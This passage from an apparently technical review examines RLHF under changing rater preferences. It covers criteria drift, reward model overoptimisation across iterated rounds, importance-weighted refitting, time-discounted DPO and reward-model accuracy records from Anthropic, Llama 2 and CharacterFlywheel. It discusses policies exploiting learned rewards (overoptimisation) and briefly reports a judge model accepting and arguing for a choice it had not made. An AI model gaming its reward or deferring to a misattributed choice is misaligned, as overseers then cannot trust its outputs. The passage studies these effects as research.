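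The error types that had no measurable effect on overall ratings were the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of outputs. Hosking and colleagues still expect people to care about harmful content and broken grammar. As with the headings in the four-response example, the samples may differ too little in fluency to show how much raters value it.

Evaluators also change their standards without being told to. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) gave nine software practitioners a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. Most used it on a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants chose criteria, graded outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and could revise both for up to 40 minutes. As they graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and added others. The researchers call this *criteria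 drift*. Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades, and one who had graded before choosing any criteria found rules that weren't in the prompt.

This is direct evidence that people revise their criteria while they judge. It is less clear that they would keep doing so across rounds of training, because the participants were working out what they wanted from a new task and could have settled on criteria after a few dozen outputs. They also graded single outputs, whose quality was not deliberately varied, and nobody measured how often a participant would have changed a choice between two outputs.

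*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that experts and ordinary users wrote before and after reading outputs. Some themes became less common afterward, possibly because the examples narrowed people's attention. The paper raises the question of whether this is genuine drift or a response to the particular outputs. The second possibility is at least as troubling for iterated training, because a policy that produces different outputs would then change the criteria too.

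*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had people rate how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was, with or without an argument for or against it written by a language model. The arguments swayed their ratings, although the question and answer were the same. This matters for RLHF because later policies may argue better for whatever they claim. However, the experiment again used ratings rather than pairwise comparisons, and the quality of the answers didn't change. In RLHF the argument would also usually be part of the response, so a rater who found the new version more convincing would be judging a different response rather than changing their judgment of the same one.

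*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses comparisons to study *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has attributed to you a choice you didn't make. In a pilot with a language model as the judge, DeepSeek-V3 chose the better response in each of 100 pairs, and the experimenter then thanked it for the opposite choice. It noticed the switch in 99 cases. In the remaining case, where its preference had been weak, it accepted the switch and argued for the response it had just rejected. The original choice was still in the conversation, so the test mostly measured whether the model could look it up. A single case can't establish that weak preferences are easier to overturn, but the possibility is worth testing with people because near-ties may become more common as a policy improves.

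### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have both varied the quality of the surrounding model responses and measured people's choices on unchanged pairs. The speech tests varied quality but collected ratings rather than choices. Simonson and Tversky measured choices on unchanged pairs, but their options were consumer goods, and quality varied only as a by-product of the exchange rate. The studies of people judging language models neither varied the quality of the surrounding responses nor measured choices on unchanged pairs.

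Such an experiment would be simple to design. Two groups of raters would judge the same test pairs, but one group would see them mixed with responses from an early policy and the other with responses from a late policy. If the late responses only affected sharpness, the choice shares on the test pairs would all move towards 50% or all move away from it. If they changed the raters' criteria, some shares would cross 50%, most likely for pairs like X and Y, where each response is better in a different way. If sharpness halved, a 73% share would fall to 62%, and detecting that fall on one pair would take nearly 300 choices from each group. Developers could look for the same changes in their own data by including the same anchor pairs in successive rounds.

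## Simulations in which the labeller's preferences are known

In a simulation, a formula or a frozen network replaces the rater, so the researcher can read its preferences directly. For language models, the replacement is usually a second, much larger reward model called the *gold reward model*. It labels the comparisons and, after training, scores the policy's responses. If the learned reward changes between rounds while the gold model stays the same, a change in the labeller's preferences can't be the cause.

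Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using a single round of training. They studied *overoptimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, and found that more comparisons reduce it.

Gold models often label more consistently than any person. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) follows Gao and colleagues in always labelling the higher-scoring response the winner, however small the difference. This is equivalent to infinite choice sharpness, so the labels determine only a ranking, and the size of the fitted gaps depends on the network and the length of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested noisier labels, drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Noise flipped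 33.6% of its 300,000 labels, about the rate expected if every pair had a true gap of 0.68. The results followed the same square-root-logarithmic curve as with clean labels, though slightly less closely.

### Four rounds with the same labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the most thorough simulation of repeated rounds. Its prompts and 7-billion-parameter gold model come from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy has 410 million parameters and most of the reward models have 70 million. In each round, the gold model compares two of the latest policy's responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trains for 6,000 steps. The penalty coefficient is 0.0001, a tenth of Bai and colleagues' value, so the policy can move a long way from its reference.

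Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every method, and varied what passes from one round to the next:

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for fitting the reward model | Newest only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round |
| Reward for training the policy | Newest reward model; average score of all models so far; lowest score from any of them; one model with averaged weights |
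| Starting policy for the round | The original fine-tuned model; the previous round's policy; a blend |

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, this collapse no longer occurred in policies that restarted from the original model, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, and its advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200.

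By round four, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its lead to the larger dataset. The runs that used only the newest comparisons are therefore more informative about sampling. The number of comparisons, the starting policy and the reward model's initial network were the same in every round, so the main difference was which policy had written the responses. These runs still improved greatly over round one. Sampling equally from all rounds (about 250 comparisons from each at round four) did slightly better than using the newest 1,000, so old comparisons evidently keep some value when the labeller hasn't changed.

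The learned reward and the gold reward moved closer together with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than those with 70 million, so at least part of the plateau came from the limits of the smaller network rather than from the reward model nearing its target.

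Combining several reward models worked less well than pooling their data. With the smaller networks, averaging the models' scores or weights did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. Using the average or lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data by round four when the networks were larger.

The choice of starting policy had the most dramatic failures. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy, meaning that the policy had become so predictable that it no longer tried many alternatives. The blended start uses

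$$\pi_k^{\text{init}}=(1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}}+\eta\,\pi_{k-1},$$

where the average is over network weights and $\eta$ controls how much of the previous round's training to keep. Blending improved steadily but couldn't rescue the seeds that had overoptimised badly. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. A fixed labeller therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy gets closer to what the labeller prefers, even when its reward model is improving.

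Wolf and colleagues also propose a finer measure of the distance between the learned and gold rewards. They rescale each set of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then compare the two distributions. The distance grew again at high divergence in every round, which suggests errors that don't show in the average score. But the measure doesn't match scores response by response, so a reward model that ranked every response in reverse would have a distance of zero if the scores were spread symmetrically. In the final round, using only the newest comparisons gave consistently low distances, but pooling gave higher gold scores, which are the better evidence.

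### Whether repeated fitting settles

Outside a simulation, a developer can't consult a gold model, but can check whether the learned reward has stopped changing. Wolf and colleagues connect this to *performative prediction*, the study of models whose use changes the data they later face. A reward model with parameters $\phi$ leads to a policy, whose responses form a distribution $\mathcal D(\phi)$. The reward model is *performatively stable* if

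$$\phi_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D(\phi_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(\phi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the fitting loss. Retraining a stable reward model on responses from its own policy returns the same reward model.

A theorem from that field shows that repeated retraining converges quickly to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF generally fails the last condition. With their penalty coefficient of $\beta=0.0001$, for example, raising one response's reward by 0.001 multiplies its odds against another response under the optimal policy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training stops far short of the optimum, but the theorem does not cover that case.

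A learned reward can be stable and still wrong. This happens in the earlier three-response example, again with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that produces all three equally often, if the developer refits the reward in each round to samples from the latest policy only. By the fourth round the policy settles at about 46% A, 39% B and 15% C. The reward then puts A ahead of B by 0.16, which implies that raters prefer A to B 54% of the time, when they actually do so 60% of the time. Further rounds reproduce this error, so a developer who monitored only the learned reward would see it converge, with no sign that it was wrong.

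### Overoptimisation as distribution shift

Ackermann and colleagues explain overoptimisation as a mismatch between the responses that the reward model learned from and those it later has to score. Call the starting policy $\pi^1$ and a later policy $\pi^i$, and let $L_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on comparisons of responses from $\pi$. Fitting to the starting policy's samples leads, with unlimited data, to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\pi^1}$. The later policy needs the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_{\pi^i}$. By definition,

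$$L_{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ)\;\geq\;L_{\pi^i}(\theta^*).$$

More comparisons from the starting policy bring the fit closer to $\theta^\circ$, so they can't remove the difference.

The two sides are equal if the network can represent the labeller's scores exactly, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that it can't. Scores that reproduce the labeller's choices may exist, unlike in the three-response example, but be too complicated for the network to represent.

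Suppose a labeller prefers a moderate number of worked examples, so that answers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 examples have true scores of 0, 2, 3 and 2. The reward model can only assign a fixed value to each additional example. If the starting policy writes answers with 0 or 1 examples, the fitted value is +2 per example, and a policy trained on this reward will add examples without limit. Once it writes answers with 2 or 3, the labeller prefers the one with 2 in 73% of comparisons, and the best fit on those answers is −1 per example. The sign reverses because the answers being compared have changed, not because of the labeller or the amount of data.

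Too little data can cause similar failures even when there is no limit on what the network can represent. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons per round, so a shortage of data probably mattered at least as much in their experiments as the network's limits did. Their design can't separate the two causes, because new samples help with both.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Instead of collecting new labels, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, gives more weight to comparisons that the latest policy would be likely to produce. This is *importance weighting*, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. For a prompt $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the weight is

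$$w=\frac{\pi^i(y_w|x)\,\pi^i(y_l|x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l|x)}{\pi^1(y_w|x)\,\pi^1(y_l|x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l|x)}=\frac{\pi^i(y_w|x)\,\pi^i(y_l|x)}{\pi^1(y_w|x)\,\pi^1(y_l|x)}.$$

To reweight the old data, the developer needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the text, because the labeller's choice probability cancels. This assumes that the labeller would make the same choices now as when labelling the old data. Otherwise, reweighting recovers the labeller's old preferences.

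The full procedure goes as follows:

1. Collect comparisons of the starting policy's responses, fit a reward model, and train the policy on it for 100,000 samples.
2. Compute the weight of every stored comparison from the latest and starting policies.
3. Refit the reward model to the same comparisons with these weights.
4. Continue training the policy on the new reward. Measure the KL penalty from the latest policy, and reset the baseline network and the optimiser's memory.
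5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

To see the effect, suppose the starting policy writes answers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 worked examples 49%, 49%, 1% and 1% of the time, and the later policy has these shares reversed. A comparison of 2 examples with 3 has a weight of $49^2=2{,}401$, a comparison of 0 with 1 has a weight of 1/2,401, and all the others have a weight of 1. The unweighted fit gives each example a value of +1.75. The weighted fit gives −0.57, which correctly discourages the later policy from adding more. (It isn't −1 because the later policy still occasionally writes answers with fewer than 2.)

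This takes a lot of data, because only about 20 in 100,000 of the old comparisons are between 2 and 3 examples, and the weighted fit depends heavily on those few. In the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove, the term that doesn't depend on the network is proportional to the largest weight $W$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping that term the same when $W$ rises from 1 to 2,401 would take nearly 6 million times as much data. Whole responses from language models can have far larger weights.

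Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This turns 2,401 into 1.008. If one comparison's original weight is $e^{100}$ times another's, the flattened weights differ by only 11%. They describe the result as roughly a geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens, but for their chat responses of 106 tokens, a geometric mean would use a power of about 0.009, or 0.005 if it covered both responses. The method they tested therefore weights comparisons much more equally than the one they analysed does.

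Even so, it improved the policies. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's response to the dataset's reference response. A stage is one fit of the reward model followed by policy training, so two stages include one refit.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
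| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and small on chat. Only the top row averages several seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. Three-stage training also had a higher win rate than standard training (70.4% against 57.0%) when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. Stages beyond the third added less. In a single run on summaries with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 71.7% after three stages, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

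The ablations do not show whether the reweighting itself contributes to the improvement, because none refits the reward model with equal weights. In the same runs, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Keeping the original reward model and only measuring the penalty from a more recent policy raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so the change in the penalty alone accounts for about two-thirds of the three-stage gain. Varying the power between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend.

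A small experiment without a language model tests the theory more directly. Points on a plane stand in for responses, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Here Ackermann and colleagues used the importance weights without flattening them. With standard training, the policy improved at first and then got worse, while the corrected version came close to the best possible reward after three stages. Importance weighting can therefore compensate for a network that is too simple, at least when the old samples cover the region the policy is moving into.

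New labels don't depend on that coverage. In the worked example, 1,000 comparisons of the later policy's answers would include about 480 between an answer with 2 examples and one with 3, compared with 20 in 100,000 old comparisons. New labels would also show whether the labeller had changed. However, collecting them takes people's time, whereas the reweighted run needed only 104 minutes of computing on top of 549. With either method, the fitted reward keeps changing as the policy changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that repeatedly refining the reward reduces the mismatch but makes the training objective non-stationary and ties the reward model and the policy into a feedback loop.

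### When the labeller changes

Other simulations change the labeller on purpose. In *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2025), Son, Bankes and colleagues add time to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y,t)-r(x,y',t)\big).$$

The scores can differ at every time step $t$, and the aim is to learn those that hold at the present time $T$. Because most of the available labels are older, the method discounts them:

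$$L(r)=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the time of comparison $i$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a label loses half its weight every 13 or 14 steps. Son and colleagues combine this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy itself to the comparisons, using $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. They call the result non-stationary DPO.

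Suppose there are 100 steps of labels and the labeller's preferences reverse at step 81. Only 20% of the labels then reflect the current preferences, but discounting with $\gamma=0.95$ gives them 65% of the weight. If the labeller used to prefer one kind of answer 73% of the time and now prefers it 27% of the time, the current reward gap is −1. An undiscounted fit gives +0.57, which has the wrong sign, while the discounted fit gives −0.27, which has the right sign but is about a quarter of the right size.

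Son and colleagues built three collections of labels with known drift and used them to fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters:

- **National opinions.** The labels come from survey answers to questions about global issues. They begin with US opinion and move gradually to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The dataset keeps only answers whose probabilities differ between the two countries by at least 0.2.
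- **A change of reward model.** One public reward model labels the responses up to step 50, 65 or 80, and another takes over from there. Son and colleagues varied the share of pairs on which the two disagree from 50% to 100%.
- **Helpfulness to safety.** The labels for a set of risky requests first follow a score for helpfulness and later one for safety, with either a sudden or a gradual change.

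Accuracy here is the share of new pairs in which the policy's implicit reward favours the response that the current labeller prefers. On national opinions, non-stationary DPO was right more than 60% of the time and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the drift itself, didn't help noticeably. Non-stationary DPO's advantage was more than 10 points when preferences changed gradually from helpfulness to safety, and as much as 20 points when a sudden change came late and affected most pairs. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the methods performed about equally.

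This accuracy measure depends only on the sign of the gap, so it can't detect a gap that is too small, like the −0.27 in the example. It also ignores the policies' actual responses. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ with a formula that contains the date of the change, which a real developer wouldn't know. That may not matter much, because on artificial data with eight-dimensional preferences, accuracy stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window, which discards labels older than a cutoff, eventually did as well but learned more slowly, and it got worse when the window was wide enough to include the old preferences.

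The theoretical guarantee also depends on how much the labeller drifts. Let $B$ be the total distance that the true parameters travel, $d$ their number of dimensions and $n$ the number of comparisons. For a simple class of policies, Son and colleagues bound the shortfall in expected reward by a quantity of order

$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With a fixed amount of drift, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for standard methods when preferences are stable. Suppose instead that the labeller drifts at a steady pace while the data accumulate. Then $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets larger with more data. The theorem is useful for drift that ends or slows down. It offers nothing for a labeller who never settles.

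A later simulation has the same limitation. *PEARL* (2026) has 75% of its simulated users gradually invert their rewards over three epochs of training, after which their preferences stay fixed. The gaps between options shrink to a third of their original size after the first epoch, are that size but reversed after the second, and are fully reversed after the third. All the methods lost reward during the change. The paper's method explored more options in that period, which helped because the users then stopped changing. Its average reward recovered from 0.589 to 0.641, and it finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy alternative.

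Two further papers address changing preferences without relearning them from a long record of dated labels. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also weights DPO by time, but for changes within a single conversation, not between rounds of labelling. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers current preferences from a few recent comparisons in its input. The model also uses people's response times, and the paper proves that this makes the reward parameters identifiable.

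### Keeping or discounting old labels

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping every comparison, while Son and colleagues did better by discounting old ones. These results don't conflict, because the experiments changed different things. Wolf and colleagues changed the samples and kept the labeller fixed. Son and colleagues assigned each response a random time step, so the labeller's preferences changed but the mix of responses didn't. In real training both can change together, so that old labels are attached to old responses. Discounting those labels would reduce the influence of outdated preferences, but it would also discard information about responses that the policy may return to.

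Discounting old comparisons when the labeller's preferences haven't changed seems to do little harm if data are plentiful. With $\gamma=0.95$ and 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps, the weighted data are about as informative as 3,900 equally weighted comparisons. Son and colleagues found that non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO when the labeller didn't change. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, which had only 1,000 comparisons per round, discarding the old ones made results visibly worse. Neither study tested a rule for deciding from the labels alone whether to keep old comparisons at full weight.

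So retraining can bring a learned reward closer to the target, but not all the way, when the target is a network with fixed weights. Human labellers' preferences may not be this stable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that RLHF and DPO both assume stable preferences, and that researchers often rely on static snapshots of people's preferences. Experiments with a gold model can't test this assumption, because the model's preferences change only when the experimenter changes them.

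## Records from production training

A developer that uses human raters can record how often its reward model agrees with each new batch of their choices. Anthropic and Meta have both published such records. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues sorted their comparisons into three tranches. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe 14 weekly batches that Meta collected for its Llama 2 chat models. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) go furthest by testing four successive reward models on four successive batches.

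These records mostly report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the response the rater chose higher than the other. Accuracy depends on how well the reward model has learned the raters' preferences and on how predictable the raters are.

### Anthropic's three tranches

The tranches differ in which model wrote the responses:

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Test accuracy |
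|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Model before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | Best of several samples, usually 16, according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies after reinforcement learning, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

In the red-teaming comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two. The accuracies are for one reward model trained on all three tranches and tested on held-out pairs from each.

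This reward model was trained on every tranche, so the fall in accuracy from 74% to 67% can't be because it was never trained on the later kind of response. Bai and colleagues conclude that better responses are harder to tell apart. If all pairs in a tranche had the same true gap and the reward model were perfect, the gap would be 1.05 in the base tranche and 0.71 in the online one. That change could come from quality differences a third smaller or from choice sharpness a third lower. A shortage of data could also explain some of the fall in accuracy, since the reward model was trained on half as many online comparisons as base helpfulness comparisons.

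They also checked whether the reward models were calibrated, that is, whether raters agreed with them as often as their score gaps implied. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated on held-out pairs. Those trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly underconfident, meaning that raters agreed with them a little more often than the gaps implied.

When Bai and colleagues tested their reward model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest three reasons: telling sophisticated responses apart takes more ability, the data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. Similar scores needn't affect calibration, because a reward model that gives two responses similar scores predicts that raters will be split. But they report that calibration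 gets worse at high scores, which they attribute to the lack of data there. During reinforcement learning, crowdworkers' choices between successive snapshots of the policy also didn't match the reward model's predictions.

This was why they collected new comparisons from each improved policy. To test whether the new comparisons helped, they trained two policies with the same settings and equal amounts of preference data. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 base comparisons and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each tranche. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

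The experiment rules out dataset size as the explanation, but three others remain. The later comparisons cover better responses, so they may have led to a more accurate estimate of a fixed reward. They also came from later crowdworkers. If standards had changed in the meantime, these workers' choices would be closer to those of the people who judged the final policies. Finally, each policy trained partly on the prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed between the two runs.

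The pool of crowdworkers was small enough that a few people joining or leaving could matter. When Bai and colleagues vetted their workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers by the quality of their writing, not by their choices. They later found that crowdworkers and Anthropic staff agreed on only about 63% of pairs.

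One result may reflect a contrast effect. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare models of different sizes that had not been through reinforcement learning, and the resulting Elo scores were closer together than in an earlier Anthropic test of similar models. They think the main cause was a different method of sampling responses, but they also suggest that the crowdworkers or their expectations may have changed, because before the test they had mostly been talking to better models. In the speech experiments, the scores of old voices moved closer together when better voices were present. Exposure to better models may have had a similar effect on pairwise choices here, but no one separated the possible causes.

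### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons. The first weekly batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, and the final three weeks supplied 45% of the total. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different variants of the model, and chose one. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

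Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs in the last category rose sharply and the share with a strong preference fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the policy improving, which left annotators to choose between two equally good responses.

The reward model's accuracy depended heavily on these labels. On held-out helpfulness pairs, it was right 80.7% of the time when the annotator had called the chosen response significantly better, 67.5% for better, 60.9% for slightly better and 54.7% for negligibly better or unsure. A change in the mix of labels can therefore change the average even if accuracy within each category stays the same. With a quarter of the pairs in each category, average accuracy would be about 66%. If the top category shrank to 10% and the bottom one grew to 40%, it would fall to about 62%.

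Annotators also agreed less when the responses were close. In separate evaluations on a seven-point scale, a measure of their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, falling near the bottom when two models had similar win rates and near the top when one was clearly better.

But other things also changed from week to week. Meta added annotators, and existing annotators became more practised. It asked for simple prompts first, then more complex ones, and deliberately collected longer conversations. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens. Harder prompts could make two responses difficult to compare even if neither was good, so the rise in near-ties doesn't by itself show that the policy had improved.

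Touvron and colleagues report that the median and maximum reward of sampled responses fell from batch to batch, which they take as evidence that the prompts became harder. But comparisons of responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find difficult prompts by selecting those with low average rewards. Their reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so they selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. In the Llama 2 data, the average length of a prompt, conversation and response together rose from 547 to 1,008 tokens, so the falling scores could partly reflect length.

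The strength labels are also hard to interpret because people adjust their ratings to the range of items they see. The rise in near-ties would understate how similar the responses had become if annotators stretched the four categories to fit smaller differences, and overstate it if they still had the large differences of the early weeks in mind.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would ignore such rescaling, since it uses only the choices. But Touvron and colleagues added a margin $m$ to the loss:

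$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

The margin is larger when the annotator reports a stronger preference, which pushes the two scores further apart. In the milder of the two versions tested, the margin is 0 for the weakest label, 1/3 for "slightly better", 2/3 for "better" and 1 for "significantly better". Suppose 73% of annotators choose the first response. The fitted gap between the scores is 1.00 if every annotator uses the weakest label, 1.17 if every annotator says "slightly better", and 1.39 if every annotator says "better". With this loss, a change in how annotators use the labels changes the reward even if every choice stays the same.

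Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons before each round of tuning because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without samples from the latest model. They set aside 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing and reported average accuracy across the pooled test sets. Pooling hides differences between weeks and gives the first week as much influence on the test as the last, although the last batch was 45 times larger. Accuracy was still improving when they added the final weeks of data. On a pooled test, some improvement would occur just because each added week makes the training data resemble another part of the test.

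A policy can also get worse without any change in the raters or the reward. The third version of the Llama 2 chat model was trained only on the second version's best responses, and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues fixed this by adding top-scoring responses from earlier versions to the training data.

### Four reward models and four batches

Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users talk with AI characters. Meta released the last eight versions to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. The aim was engagement, so annotators chose the more engaging of two responses instead of the more helpful or accurate one.

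The team collected comparisons in two ways. For *static* data, annotators read an existing conversation, from testers or real users, and judged two versions of its final response. For *interactive* data, annotators talked with the character themselves and judged two responses at each turn. The alternatives came from a pool of policies or from prompting a model to rewrite a response. The team filtered the pairs, for example by differences in length and emoji count, so that the reward model wouldn't rely on superficial features.

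They trained a new reward model on all the data so far whenever a new batch arrived, and tested each model on the September, October, November and December 2024 batches. Each cell below gives the accuracy on static data and then on interactive data. Italics mark batches that arrived after the reward model's training data ended.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data to December |
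|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | *57.2% / 50.3%* | *55.8% / 50.0%* | *57.5% / 51.3%* | 65.2% / 57.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | *55.7% / 51.0%* | *55.5% / 52.1%* | 67.2% / 62.7% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | *61.9% / 54.6%* | 72.0% / 63.2% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% | 74.6% / 65.0% |

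On later batches, the reward models got about 55–60% of static pairs right and about 50–55% of interactive pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Once a batch entered the training data, accuracy on it rose by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy on older batches stayed about the same or improved slightly.

Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that successive batches are compatible and that the reward model learns from new batches without losing what it learned from earlier ones. They attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent.

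### Whether the test pairs were new to the reward model

The italic figures are for held-out data, since a reward model can't have learned from comparisons that didn't yet exist. Nie and colleagues don't say whether the other figures also come from pairs kept out of training. They say they separated training and evaluation conversations for a different test, which measured how often the reward model scores a new policy above the old one.

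If the figures include training pairs, the gain on a new batch could be partly memorisation. A reward model that memorised its training data would do well on the batches it had seen and poorly on all others, regardless of their age. The table closely resembles this pattern. The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches, with no sign of decline over time.

In another experiment in the same paper, the team did split the data, training reward models on one part and testing them on another. The data consisted of pairs from user traffic, each judged by three annotators. Training improved accuracy by at most 2.4 points when one annotator's choice counted as correct, and by at most 5.8 points on pairs where all three had agreed. These gains are far smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the batch table. However, the baseline was already right on 67% of the unanimous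 pairs, so it had probably learned from similar data and had less room to improve.

There is also evidence against heavy memorisation. No reward model exceeded 67% accuracy on the interactive batches in its training data, although each had 70 billion parameters and could probably have memorised more. Touvron and colleagues trained on each comparison only once, which leaves less room for memorising, because they had found that longer training led to overfitting.

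The rising scores in the last column don't show whether what the reward model learned from one batch carried over to the next, because the test data include all four batches. The September model was trained on only the first batch, and the December model on all four. Adding each batch to the training data would raise the overall score even if nothing carried over.

The clearest sign of such carry-over is in the December batch. The September model got 57.5% of the batch's static pairs right, the October model 55.5%, and the November model 61.9%. Interactive accuracy rose from 51.3% to 52.1% to 54.6% across the same models. All three were tested on the same held-out pairs, so memorisation can't explain the improvement, but it is much smaller than the gain from training on the December batch itself.

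### Why an old reward model fails on a new batch

One possible cause of the lower accuracy is that two samples may become more alike in quality as the policy improves, which makes the raters' choices harder to predict. This would limit any reward model, including one trained on the new batch. This fits the Anthropic data, where accuracy remained lower on later tranches after training on them. In the *CharacterFlywheel* table, however, the December model did as well on the December static batch as on September's. If those figures are for held-out pairs, greater similarity between samples can't explain why the earlier reward models did so badly, but it remains a possible explanation if the figures are for training pairs.

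Calibration would help show whether an old reward model is less accurate on a new batch because the pairs are closer in quality. Suppose its accuracy on the batch is about 56%. If it gives most of the pairs score gaps of about 0.24, its predicted accuracy is also about 56%, and closer pairs are a good explanation. If the gaps are about 1, its predicted accuracy is 73%, so something else must have changed. Nie and colleagues report only accuracy for their batches.

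New prompts could lower a reward model's accuracy even if raters applied the same standards. Meta introduced image generation in September 2024 and, in the next version, let the model choose when to add an image. A reward model trained on earlier conversations would have had little data on when people like unrequested images.

Some data collection also targeted the reward model's known mistakes. After finding that the reward model favoured English responses to users who wrote in Hindi, Nie and colleagues gathered extra comparisons to correct this. An old reward model will do badly on pairs collected to correct its mistakes, so a batch with more of these pairs will appear to differ more from the previous batch.

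New raters or new instructions would have a similar effect. Nie and colleagues say they adjusted their guidelines only minimally, but they also report changing them after version 12, released in late November 2024, because they thought that version used too many emojis. The questions that annotators answered about each response also changed over time. A new instruction about emojis could reverse the choice between two responses even if the annotators' own tastes stayed the same. That would count as a change in the target if the target is what the developer asks raters to reward, but not if it is what the raters like.

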